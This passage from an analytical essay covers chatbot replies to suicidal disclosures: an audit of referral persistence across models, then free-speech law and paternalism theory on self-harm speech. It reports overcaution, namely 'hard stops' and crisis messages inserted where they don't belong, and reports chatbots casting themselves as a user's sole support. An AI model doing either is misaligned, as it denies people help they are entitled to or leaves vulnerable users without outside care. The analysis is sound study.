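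| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral after all ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
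| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Persistence alone gives a misleading picture of some chatbots. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral at once, but it asked about the user's safety each time, and in 76% of conversations it recommended outside help again after the user had changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever stopped recommending outside help, but it rarely asked about safety, and it offered to continue the conversation in only 0.7% of its replies to refusals. That resembles Google's policy of redirecting users instead of talking to them. DeepSeek's model gave a referral in every conversation, although the company's terms didn't mention self-harm.

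Chatbots also differed in how often they recommended restricting access to means of self-harm. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 97.3% of its replies after a refusal, and Grok 4.7 did so in none.

The chatbots that stopped referring users to outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis lines for two countries. After the user declined, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about safety without mentioning outside help again. The reply is kind, but it accepts the role the user offered. Gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to help someone in a suicidal crisis, aims instead to connect the person with help.

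It also teaches people to find out why someone is refusing help. Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. A user who fears involuntary hospitalization learns nothing new from repeated mentions of a crisis line, but might disclose that fear if asked.

More serious disclosures made chatbots somewhat more persistent, though persistence depended much more on the chatbot than on how serious the disclosure was. The average number of refusals rose from 3.01 after a passive wish to be dead to 4.27 after a stated intention to act. Severity had a greater effect on whether chatbots gave a new referral after the change of subject. They did so in 68.4% of conversations that began with an intention to act, compared with 40.0% of those that began with a passive wish.

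Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less each time. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines and slightly in the Gemini Flash line, and it was already close to zero in the two Claude lines. The study can't show why persistence fell, and the declines don't prove that the newer chatbots are more dangerous.

Nobody has shown that repeating a referral helps users. The study had no human participants, so it measured what chatbots wrote, not whether anyone sought help or came to harm. Repeating a referral has a reasonable justification, since a person who refuses once may be undecided, but seeing the same message ten times may convince a lonely user that the chatbot isn't listening. Earlier programs that encouraged people to seek help improved their attitudes toward doing so but, on average, didn't change their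 behavior.

The study provides even less evidence about chatbots staying silent. Most of the chatbots that stopped recommending help kept asking about the user's safety. The script also changed the subject soon after a chatbot stopped, so the study doesn't show whether the chatbot would have recommended help again if the user had kept talking about suicide.

The simulated user repeated the same lines in English to every chatbot, while real users explain themselves, change their minds, and have an age and a history. The researchers tested the models through a programming interface, without the instructions and filters that consumer apps may add. For example, Claude's own app might show a helpline banner even when the model's reply contains no referral. A language model classified the content of the replies, and a researcher who checked 100 of them agreed with 90.9% of its classifications.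 The persistence results are more reliable, because two models' classifications of whether a reply contained a referral matched 98.6% of the time.

### Over-refusal and misplaced crisis messages

An audit like this one can't detect over-refusal, because every simulated user had disclosed suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that answered every message with a helpline number, whatever the subject, would have received the maximum score of ten for persistence.

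Most of the direct evidence on harmless requests comes from the companies, and it suggests less over-refusal than critics might expect. Anthropic's refusal rate on its own test requests was very low, and OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with safety summaries and those written without them. But over-refusal is more likely with ambiguous questions, such as the mother's question about what to lock away, than in everyday chats.

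Some clinical researchers think the problem is real. In a 2026 preprint cited by Nepal and colleagues, BN, Sherrill and colleagues argue that safety training can make chatbots less clinically helpful by leading them to insert crisis resources where they don't belong. McBain and colleagues, quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz, criticize "hard stops", in which the chatbot refers the user to a crisis line and goes no further. They accept that the referral may help but call the lost conversation a possible missed opportunity.

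Two chatbots can withhold the same information and still treat the user very differently. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce several replies to a request for a self-harm method. One acknowledges the user's pain, lists crisis lines and suggests friends, doctors and spiritual leaders to contact. Another is a one-sentence refusal with a web link. Neither gives the dangerous detail, so the shorter reply is no safer.

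Whether a crisis message is misplaced can depend on what prompted it. In just over half of the audit's conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help again after the user had asked to talk about something else. A helpline number in an answer about castles looks absurd out of context, but it is easy to defend if the user has just said they intend to die that day. It would be much harder to defend if a filter had mistaken a historian's question for a disclosure.

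### Can a company's own rule be a free-speech problem?

A user can't challenge a company's voluntary rule under the First Amendment, but some critics argue that such rules restrict free expression anyway. Brown quotes a 2024 review by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who concluded that AI companies' content policies "do not align with the benchmark international human rights standards" and restrict far more than any legitimate interest justifies. They did not recommend that governments intervene.

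The main treaty on free speech, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, allows a state to restrict expression only by law and only where necessary for certain aims, including public health and the rights of others. The treaty binds states, so applying it to a company is a moral rather than a legal argument. By its standard, a rule against giving instructions for self-harm is easy to justify, because it protects health and withholds only the dangerous detail. A rule that ends the conversation is harder to call necessary when other chatbots withhold the same detail and keep talking.

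The 2024 criticism is weaker as an argument about self-harm because the examples of possible bias that Brown takes from it are political, such as the treatment of transgender athletes. The criticism also describes an earlier generation of rules, and OpenAI has since moved from flat refusals to safe completions.

Defenders of the companies reply that a developer is entitled to decide what its product says. Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, whom Brown also quotes, argue that companies train and refine their models to favor the content they prefer and inhibit other content. On this view, a company that declines to discuss suicide methods is making an editorial choice, much as a magazine does when it follows guidelines on reporting suicide.

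Brown questions whether every safeguard counts as expression. Under *Spence v. Washington*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision, conduct is expressive if the person intends to convey a message and the audience would probably understand it. Users may see no message in a guardrail that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual. A crisis banner would easily pass this test because its purpose is to tell the user something. A hidden filter that makes answers vaguer would be less likely to pass.

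The companies' power is a further objection, but the moral duty that some philosophers assign to large platforms is hard to extend to chatbots. The philosopher Matthew Kramer bases that duty on the platforms' control of public forums. A private conversation with a chatbot has no wider audience, and a user who is refused an answer can still speak to everyone else. An adult whom Gemini redirects can also try ChatGPT, so the differences between companies' rules provide some protection against any one company's rules, although a person in crisis is unlikely to compare policies before starting a conversation.

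Users can look elsewhere only if they know that a rule has affected the answer. If a local law requires ChatGPT to leave out more than OpenAI's own rules do, OpenAI wants the assistant to tell the user what kind of information it removed and why. A similar notice about the company's own limits would let the student with the *Romeo and Juliet* essay know that a safety rule had cut the answer short.

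## Whose free speech is at stake when a language model speaks?

Suppose a state forbids chatbots to discuss suicide with adults, without exception. The law stops a chatbot from encouraging a user to die, but also from telling a mother what to lock away at home or giving a voter the arguments on an assisted dying bill. Anyone who challenges the law under the First Amendment has to show whose rights it violates. The law professor Cass Sunstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) that even a law aimed at a particular opinion is unconstitutional only if it infringes somebody's rights.

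Free speech questions about a pamphlet naturally start with the author's rights, but a chatbot's reply has no obvious author. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore proposed three possible holders of the right to free speech: the model, the user who reads the reply, and the company that developed the model.

### The model

A common objection to giving language models rights is that rights protect interests, and language models have none. Brown describes a version by the philosophers Basl and Bowen, who argue that a system can hold rights only if it has well-being, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, and that it can have well-being only if it is conscious. They conclude that AI systems have no rights because they are not conscious. Christian List, another philosopher, agrees that an unconscious system can't hold rights for its own sake, but notes that people sometimes grant rights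 to an entity for the sake of others, as they do with corporations.

The claim that AI systems aren't conscious is open to doubt. Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Brown also cites, argues that neither experts nor the public know whether they are, and that this is unlikely to change soon. Someone who takes this uncertainty seriously might give models a few rights as a precaution, but free speech would be a strange one to start with. A conscious model might suffer from mistreatment, but it is hard to see how never discussing suicide would make it worse off.

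Drawing on the philosophy of language, Butlin and Viebahn argue that only a speaker whom others can sanction can assert anything. A friend who keeps giving bad advice loses people's trust and is worse off for it, whereas a broken thermometer is no worse off when people stop trusting it. They think a language model is like the thermometer, even if negative feedback changes its behavior. If they are right, a chatbot that gives a crisis line's opening hours asserts nothing, but the user still learns the hours, just as someone who checks a working thermometer learns the temperature. Their argument therefore weakens the model's claim to be a speaker but not the user's interest in the answer. It doesn't settle the model's claim either, because the First Amendment also protects music and fiction, which need not assert anything.

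In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the legal scholars Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued for First Amendment coverage of machine speech. They imagined computers so independent that their speech would be "theirs, not ours", and found little in First Amendment theory or doctrine to exclude it. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, summarizes their reasons. Machine speech could enrich democratic culture and help people discover the truth, and if machines ever acquired a morally important autonomy, protecting their speech would respect it. All but the last of these reasons concern the people who read the machine's output. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) likewise finds that Massaro and Norton's position is based on the value of listeners and the wish to limit government suppression.

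Salib replies that everything Massaro and Norton say about machines is also true of Belgians, who contribute to democratic culture, seek the truth and have autonomy. Yet the Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, so being a valuable speaker is not enough to have free speech rights. In 1983 a federal appeals court likewise remarked in a footnote that a cat is not a "person" whom the Bill of Rights protects, in a case about whether Blackie the Talking Cat needed a business license.

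Tim Wu argued in 2013 that search engines and similar systems are mere tools that help one person communicate with another, and that they can't identify with the information they handle. Garvey answered that people often can't either. Drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral judgment, he noted that some of what humans say comes from unconscious emotion rather than reflection. Brown thinks this overlooks people's capacity to endorse or reject what they say, which they have even when they don't use it. Someone who snaps at a friend, for example, can later decide whether they meant it. Brown doubts that a chatbot has this capacity, even though it can produce an apology.

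Brown's answer defeats Garvey's analogy but doesn't fully defend Wu's argument. A communication tool normally connects people, but someone who writes to a chatbot about suicide has no person replying. Calling the model a tool therefore explains why it has no rights, but not whose message the user receives. Brown challenges the view that anything that produces speech is a speaker with speech rights by asking what those rights would be for if the machine has no interests. Under present law, then, the state's ban doesn't wrong anyone by silencing the model.

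### The user

As Brown observes, a user can ask a chatbot anything, even if the law restricts the answer. But the ban could limit what some users can say to others. A widow who wants help editing an essay about her husband's suicide is using the chatbot much as she would use a word processor, and Sunstein argues that when AI is a person's instrument, a limit on its output is a limit on the person. Salib objects that asking for a text doesn't make someone its author. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about pasta, the haiku is Betty's. His objection is right about most conversations on suicide, in which the user wants an answer rather than a draft. It is less convincing about the widow, and Salib accepts that chatbots can be tools for speech, though he thinks courts should apply a less strict test to limits on tools.

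Users who want an answer must rely on a different right, the listener's own right to receive information. Sunstein and Salib disagree about how strong this right is, and their disagreement centers on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972).

Ernest Mandel, a Belgian writer who called himself a revolutionary Marxist, had an invitation to speak at Stanford, but federal law barred advocates of world communism from entering the United States. The Attorney General could have made an exception but refused to, saying that Mandel had abused an earlier visit. Mandel had no First Amendment rights because he was a foreigner abroad, but the American professors who wanted to hear him did, and they sued along with him. The Supreme Court agreed that the refusal affected the professors' rights as listeners but ruled against them. It held that the government has such broad power over who enters the country that a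 legitimate, good-faith reason was enough to justify the refusal.

Sunstein emphasizes that the Court recognized the audience's rights although the speaker had none, and he attributes the professors' defeat to the peculiarities of immigration law. He infers that government must adequately justify any restriction on AI output that people want to read. For example, he considers a hypothetical law forbidding AI to discuss foreign policy presumptively unconstitutional. The ban on discussing suicide has the same form. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* likewise concludes that a law regulating a chatbot's message faces strict scrutiny.

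Salib thinks the professors lost because a listener's right is weak when the speaker has none. He compares their case with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the government tried and failed to deport a union organizer over communist literature. The organizer lived in the United States and had speech rights of his own, and Salib concludes that those rights made the difference. He may be right, but the organizer was also already in the country, while Mandel was asking to enter it. The Court in *Mandel* described Congress's power as covering both entry and the right to remain, which supports Salib's reading, but comparing the two cases can't show which difference mattered.

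An older case helps the listener more. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, calls *Mandel* "a wash" and relies instead on decisions such as *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted to receive the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. A federal law let the post office withhold it until he returned a card requesting it. The Court struck the law down because it burdened the reader's rights. Under the rule courts now apply to foreigners abroad, the Chinese publisher had no rights, so *Lamont* is hard to reconcile with Salib's view that listeners have only weak protection when the speaker has no rights. The state's ban would also burden the listener more than the postal law did, because it would withhold the conversation altogether instead of requiring a postcard.

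*Journal of Free Speech Law*, a post on Eugene Volokh's legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the introduction to a 2023 paper he wrote with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson. They are inclined to protect AI output partly because of its creators' rights but "likely more significantly" because of users' rights to listen and to speak. In a passage that Brown quotes, they argue that even a neutrally worded law restricting output about abortion, gender identity or climate change would keep users from arguments that might bear on their political and moral decisions. A law restricting output about assisted dying would do the same to voters who have to decide on that issue.

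A right to information can also support regulation. The philosopher Marciel, whom Brown discusses, bases this right on each citizen's interest in being well informed and in having well-informed fellow citizens. He leaves open whether the right only bars government from interfering or also obliges it to act, for instance by making private media present controversial issues fairly. If it obliges government to act, a state could argue that requiring chatbots to tell users where to find help serves the right, though it could not argue this for a law that forbids chatbots to tell them.

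### The developer

OpenAI could argue that the ban violates its own rights, because what ChatGPT writes about suicide reflects the company's choices. Its best precedent would be *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts, on the ground that the platforms discriminated against conservatives. The Supreme Court's majority treated the platforms' choices about their feeds as expression, even though other people wrote the posts. As Barthold acknowledges, the Court didn't strictly need this reasoning to decide the cases. It sent both back because the lower courts hadn't properly assessed the claim that the laws were unconstitutional in all or most of their applications. But the majority included the passage to guide those courts, so lawyers treat it as more than an aside.

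In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company lets a language model determine which posts are "hateful". She didn't answer the question, though the judge in *Garcia* later drew on it. The doubt is more serious for chatbots than for the feeds she had in mind, because a chatbot's language model produces the words itself instead of sorting posts that people wrote.

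Barthold replies that many human choices go into a chatbot. Developers choose what to train the model on, which goals to train it toward and what to prohibit. The digital-rights group EFF gives the example of a company instructing human raters to reward replies that accept the scientific consensus on climate change, or replies that deny it. Barthold thinks a human choice at any stage is enough for free-speech protection if the end product is expressive. Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, and the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston even though they had let almost everyone march.

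He also points to early 2024, when Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People were angry with Google, which he takes as proof that they saw the pictures as the company's expression. Their anger doesn't prove this, because people also get angry with a carmaker whose brakes fail, without thinking that the brakes express an opinion. The episode shows that Google controlled the output, which may be a reason to hold it responsible, but a company can control a product without expressing anything through it.

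Salib argues that a video game designer sets out to convey something and works to keep the game on message, while the developers of a language model want it to be able to write about everything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle and a subject on which OpenAI's engineers probably have no message to convey. Training a model to be kind or cautious doesn't change this. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother hasn't declared her own love for Aunt Jennifer. Volokh, in an article for Lawfare, compared AI companies with publishers who set the direction of a newspaper. But an editor can read an article before it is published, and nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's replies before they reach users.

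Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would let courts decide such disputes on evidence, such as how much of the training data humans wrote or how far prompts shape the output. He thinks the output of current chatbots is still linked to humans. Barthold rejects any such measurement because courts would then have to ask how much choice went into a photograph or an editor's gut feeling.

The developer seems to have a stronger free speech claim against a state ban on discussing suicide than against a law about rootworms. The ban would force ChatGPT to change the subject, which OpenAI deliberately tells it not to do in its rulebook, so the case looks much more like *Moody*. Salib could answer that OpenAI uses the rulebook to teach the model how to behave, as the mother teaches her child, and that the reply is still not OpenAI's speech. That argument would be harder to make about a fixed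 message, such as a helpline banner, because the company chose the words in advance.

A case against the ban based on developers' free speech would be stronger for some developers than for others. DeepSeek, whose terms of use did not mention self-harm, would find it harder to show that it had a considered editorial policy. Being Chinese may also count against it, since Salib notes that the Supreme Court has denied First Amendment rights to foreign organizations operating abroad. Other people download a model and run it on their own computers, perhaps long after its developer has lost interest in it. Yet under the ban, all of these users would lose the same answer to the same question. A theory that protected only people whose chatbot came from an American company with a detailed rulebook would poorly explain what is wrong with the ban.

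Courts may nonetheless find the developer's argument easier to accept. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information toward protecting editorial autonomy. Sunstein, who favors the listener's right, concedes that this right has developed little since the late 1980s. A company's lawyers would be wise to argue both the developer's right and the listener's.

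### A law against criticizing the governor

Salib thinks that when a model generates text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no rights, the developer has no particular message, and the user is asking rather than speaking. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people who make it up, so if none of them is speaking through the model, its output isn't protected as the company's speech either.

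An argument that would let a state ban chatbot output critical of its governor must be flawed. One such argument is that the ban censors nobody because nobody is speaking. Sunstein considers a similar law protecting the president and calls the idea that government may regulate AI speech however it likes "abhorrent".

Under Salib's argument, a state could not ban chatbots from criticizing the governor. He denies that AI output is protected speech, but he accepts that people have a protected interest in reading it, so the state needs at least a legitimate reason to restrict it. Shielding the governor from criticism is not a legitimate reason. He also cites *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), a dispute over books that a school board had removed from its libraries. As he reads it, government may sometimes favor one viewpoint when it limits access to information that no identifiable speaker is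 trying to supply, but not in a "narrowly partisan or political" way. A ban on criticizing the governor is partisan in that way. So even the leading argument against protecting AI output relies on listeners' rights to explain why this ban is unconstitutional.

This protection is weak, however. A legislature could ban chatbots from discussing the governor's conduct at all and say that it wanted to prevent false rumors about state officials. In *Mandel*, the Court accepted the government's stated reason even though the statute openly targeted communists. If courts deferred to a state in the same way when it regulated chatbots, the ban might survive.

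The two theories lead to different results when applied to suicide. Sunstein would treat the ban as a restriction on a subject and require a strong justification. Under Salib's approach, a state that sincerely wanted to prevent suicide would have a legitimate, nonpartisan reason, and the ban might well stand even though it would block the mother and the voter.

Salib has a serious reason for wanting a lenient test. He is mainly concerned with catastrophes such as chemical attacks, and he doubts that developers can train a model to withhold only the most dangerous output. Effective rules would therefore also have to restrict what he calls a "buffer zone" of less dangerous output. The public may lose little if that output is about chemical weapons. But a buffer zone around suicide would cover information that people need, including an answer to the mother's question, help with the student's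 essay on *Romeo and Juliet* and much of what suicide prevention organizations publish.

### Words that nobody chose, written for one reader

The Supreme Court's cases on the right to receive information all involved human speakers. People wrote the *Peking Review*, and Mandel would have given his own lecture. When a chatbot replies to a user, no human has chosen the sentences. Some critics think this puts the reply outside the First Amendment. According to Lawfare's summary, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that machine output lacks "speech certainty" because no human speaker knows what the model will produce as it produces it. Navaroli reports that Meetali Jain, whose organization brought the Character.AI suit, takes the similar view that chatbots produce words, but not all words are speech.

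Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* describes a brief that a University of Colorado law clinic filed for three youth organizations. The brief compared free speech with copyright, which doesn't protect works without a human author. This comparison is a stronger argument against the developer's free speech claim than against the user's. Copyright gives authors control over their work, so it makes sense to withhold it when there is no author. But the right to receive information belongs to the reader, who exists whether or not there is an author.

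The opposite view also needs better support than it usually gets. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, calls the search for a human speaker a "side quest" because courts already protect corporate, anonymous and fictional speech. But people wrote all of that speech, even if readers can't identify the writers. Lyons argues more convincingly that the injury is to the user, such as a patient who is denied an answer about a diagnosis.

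Sunstein's hardest example is the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives answers such as "Most likely" when its owner asks a question and shakes it. He accepts that his argument would make it unconstitutional for a legislature to require the toy to answer questions about the president favorably, even though the toy has no opinions and chance picks its answers. The legislature would be using the toy to tell people what to think of the president. The best reason to protect words that no human chose is that government control over answers is dangerous whether a person, a machine or chance would otherwise have supplied them.

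A further objection is that the right to read covers only what already exists. Lamont's magazine was already in the mail, while a chatbot's reply doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, so a state that prevents the reply has arguably taken nothing away. Barthold responds with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if booksellers had to answer for the contents of every book, they would stock fewer, and the public would have less to read. Those books also existed already, so *Smith* isn't a perfect match, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that. A law that made people afraid to write new books about suicide would also restrict readers, and no court would dismiss their complaint because the books were still unwritten.

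The listener's claim is in some ways stronger when a chatbot writes for one person who asked for the text. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical machine that generates thousands of political attack messages on its own and posts them across social media. People who see the messages did not ask for them, and some would be glad if the law stopped the machine. A user who asks a chatbot about suicide has chosen the source and the subject, often in the privacy of home, and may want an answer about a situation that no published book describes.

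Yet the classic defense of free speech also assumes that ideas meet opposition. A doctor or a bereaved parent can reply to a pamphlet that romanticizes suicide. Nobody else sees a private chat, so nobody can object, and the text adapts to the person it is influencing. Barthold trusts citizens to weigh what they read and decide for themselves. That trust is easier to share when the reader is comparing arguments about a bill than when a chatbot has spent weeks agreeing with the reader's despair. The listener still has a right in the second case, but the interest behind it is much weaker because the conversation offers little to weigh.

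The word "information" can also make the right sound narrower than it is. The mother and the voter want facts and arguments, the clearest examples of information, but someone who discloses suicidal thoughts may want only a sympathetic reply. In 1969 the Supreme Court described the public's right as one of access to "social, political, esthetic, moral, and other ideas and experiences", which is broad enough to include that conversation. Brown likewise connects free speech with people's need to understand themselves and develop their emotional capacities. He thinks it is still an open question whether a language model can help them do so, but he considers it hasty to rule out the possibility. The state's ban would rule it out for every adult who wanted to talk about suicide.

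## When may speech be restricted because a listener might harm themself?

Most limits on speech protect someone other than the listener. Libel law protects the person a false story is about, and a law against inciting a riot protects the people the rioters would harm. A limit on talk about self-harm protects the listener, who may have asked to hear it and would be the one to act on it. Philosophers who defend free speech have usually distrusted limits meant to protect the listener, but they mostly had in mind someone who could weigh what they heard, and a person in a suicidal crisis may be unable to do that.

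### Protecting people from their own choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. People may argue or plead with an adult for the adult's own good, but not compel them. Mill applied this harm principle to advice as well, reasoning that if people are free to do something at their own risk, they must also be free to discuss it and give each other suggestions. Suicide nearly always hurts other people, since it leaves a family in grief. But Mill's followers can't rely much on that grief to justify restrictions, because a state that could forbid whatever causes a family grief could also forbid a dangerous job or an unsuitable marriage.

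Mill allowed exceptions to the principle, which doesn't cover children. He also thought that anyone may hold back a traveler who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time for a warning, because the traveler doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, he thought a warning was enough, unless the traveler is a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect. He was unsure about advisers who earn their living by promoting what society regards as an evil, such as the keeper of a gambling house. This doubt applies only partly to a company that sells subscriptions to a companion chatbot, because the company may profit from long conversations but doesn't profit from self-harm.

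The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made the argument more precise in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He held that government may not restrict speech merely because it persuades people that a harmful act is worth doing. He reasoned that people who see themselves as autonomous want to decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, so they couldn't accept a government with the authority to keep bad reasons from them.

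Scanlon's principle doesn't protect someone who supplies the means of doing harm. He imagines an inventor who discovers an easy way to make nerve gas and hands out the recipe. The state may stop the inventor, because the recipe gives readers the ability to do harm rather than a reason to do it. By the same logic, a state could forbid a chatbot to explain a method of suicide, but couldn't forbid it to argue that suicide is sometimes reasonable. Scanlon later thought his principle too rigid, but American courts draw much the same line between means and reasons.

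In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism by whether the person has really made a choice. He rejected hard paternalism, which overrides a competent adult's voluntary choice for that adult's own good. Soft paternalism prevents harm that the person has not truly chosen, perhaps because of ignorance, pressure or a disturbed state of mind. It also allows a temporary intervention to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Voluntariness is a matter of degree, and Feinberg wanted a higher standard where the harm is graver and harder to undo. Because death is grave and permanent, a decision to die needs to be very voluntary before others have to stand aside.

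An acute suicidal crisis weakens the case for leaving the listener alone under all three theories. It can narrow a person's thinking until no other way out seems possible. It also often passes within hours or days, and most people at high risk do not go on to die by suicide. Someone in this state resembles Mill's agitated traveler. Scanlon's argument is weaker here because it protects the authority of a person's own judgment, which the crisis has disturbed. Feinberg's theory fits best, because delay may save the life of someone who would decide differently after months of reflection, and it does little harm to someone who wouldn't.

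Soft paternalism requires some sign of impairment other than the wish to die, or at least enough time to look for one. If the wish alone proved incompetence, nobody could competently choose to die, including a terminally ill adult who had considered it for a year and discussed it with doctors.

One listener's crisis also does not justify restricting everyone else. A voter who wants to read the arguments about an assisted dying bill is not impaired, but a rule that withholds those arguments from all users treats them all as impaired. Soft paternalism gives a reason to help the person in crisis, but helping does not always require withholding speech. If direct questions about suicide are safe, as the trials suggest, a chatbot that ends the conversation may be restricting speech without protecting anyone.

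### A test written for crowds

US courts have no special test for speech that leads a listener to self-harm. They have mostly borrowed one from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about political violence. A Ku Klux Klan leader had warned in a speech that there might have to be some revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law did not distinguish advocacy from incitement, which is unprotected. Under the Court's test, the government may punish a speaker for encouraging people to break the law only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

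The Court showed how strict this is in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). As police cleared a street during an antiwar demonstration, a protester shouted that the crowd would take the street later. The Court held that Indiana could not punish him. He had addressed nobody in particular, and his words were at worst a call for illegal action at some indefinite future time.

The incitement test is hard to apply to suicide because suicide is not a crime in the states whose cases follow, so someone who encourages it is not obviously encouraging lawless action. Some courts have set this problem aside and asked whether the speaker meant to bring about an imminent suicide, but the Minnesota Supreme Court decided that the incitement exception could not apply.

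### Songs, games and magazines

In 1984 a 19-year-old Californian with alcohol and emotional problems died by suicide after listening to albums by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne all evening. His family sued Osbourne and his record company. They alleged that one song presented suicide as the only way out, and that a 28-second passage contained half-hidden words urging it. They also alleged that Osbourne cultivated troubled young listeners and sang to them as "you", so that a fan could feel Osbourne was addressing him personally.

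The family lost their case, *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* Croskey (1988) wrote for a California appeals court that music could count as incitement only if the singer specifically intended listeners to kill themselves immediately and the music was likely to make them do so. It wasn't enough that a listener had reacted this way. The court reasoned that the lyrics didn't order anyone to do anything at a particular time, and that reasonable people don't take lyrics literally. Osbourne was free to express the view that suicide is an acceptable answer to an unbearable life, which Croskey called an idea with a long intellectual tradition. The court also refused to let the family recover damages under a lower standard, because musicians who feared lawsuits would avoid dark subjects.

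The opinion compares Osbourne's songs with a radio contest. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California station had told listeners where a disc jockey was driving and promised a prize to the first one to reach him. Two teenagers racing there forced another driver off the road, killing him. California's highest court held the station liable and briefly rejected its free-speech defense. Croskey explained that the station had urged people on in real time, while Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier, with no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners." This comparison is the most useful part of the opinion for chatbots, because a chatbot's conversation is a dynamic interaction with a particular listener.

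Another of these cases concerned an accident rather than self-harm in the usual sense. In 1981 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, described a dangerous sexual practice and warned readers at least ten times that it could kill them. A 14-year-old boy read the article, tried the practice and died. A jury awarded his mother and a friend $182,000 in total on the theory that the article had incited him. A federal appeals court threw out the award in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (Rubin, 1987).

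The court accepted that the boy had read the article just before he died and that no psychological abnormality explained his reaction. But it held that an article full of warnings could not fairly be read as advocacy, let alone incitement. The family had complained about unnecessary detail, and the court replied that detail might matter in some other case but did not make this description incitement. Rubin added that if publishers were liable whenever they negligently contributed to an injury by publishing a dangerous idea, an article about hang-gliding could lead to liability too. The First Amendment, he wrote, is "not based on the naive belief that speech can do no harm." It reflects a judgment that the benefits of freely exchanging ideas outweigh the harm.

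He also doubted that the *Brandenburg* test suited a magazine, and quoted Mill to explain why. Mill thought that the press should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Unlike a mob, a magazine's reader has time to stop and think. Someone in crisis reading a chatbot's replies late at night is also alone, but may have as little chance to reflect as the mob.

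Judge Edith Jones agreed with the result only because of how the lawyers had argued the case. She argued that a state should be able to make a publisher pay for a child's death, and that "no federal court has held that death is a legitimate price" for free speech. She proposed weighing the state's interest in the child's life against the value of the particular speech, and she thought speech in a magazine that sold sexual arousal rather than ideas had very little value. Her approach would help a family that sued over a chatbot's romantic role-play. It would also require judges to rank speech by its worth, and some would surely give Osbourne's songs a low rank.

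The appeals court decided *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* without reaching the First Amendment, though lawyers often list it with these cases. A Kentucky mother claimed that the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons had so dominated her son's mind that it drove him to suicide. The trial judge ruled that the First Amendment barred her claim. The appeals court affirmed the result under Kentucky's ordinary negligence law instead (Nelson, 1990). The game's materials didn't mention suicide, and its maker had no reason to foresee a death that the boy's own mother hadn't foreseen. The only way the maker could have kept the game from every fragile player was not to sell it.

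The court also followed an old rule that suicide usually breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and a death. One exception applies when a jailer or other custodian knows that a person in their care is suicidal and negligently fails to protect them. That exception does not apply to the maker of a board game, which knows nothing about the person playing it and has nobody in its care.

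Other courts have ruled much as the California court did. The Volokh Conspiracy lists several cases in which courts rejected claims over self-inflicted injuries, accidental or intentional, on First Amendment grounds. In one, an 11-year-old had partly blinded himself copying a stunt from *The Mickey Mouse Club*. In 1992, the Supreme Court let stand two more rulings in Osbourne's favor, over the deaths of two teenagers in Georgia (Los Angeles Times, *POP/ROCK*, 1992). *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, by the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2025), explains that Character.AI has relied on this body of law in its defense.

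### Urging one person to die

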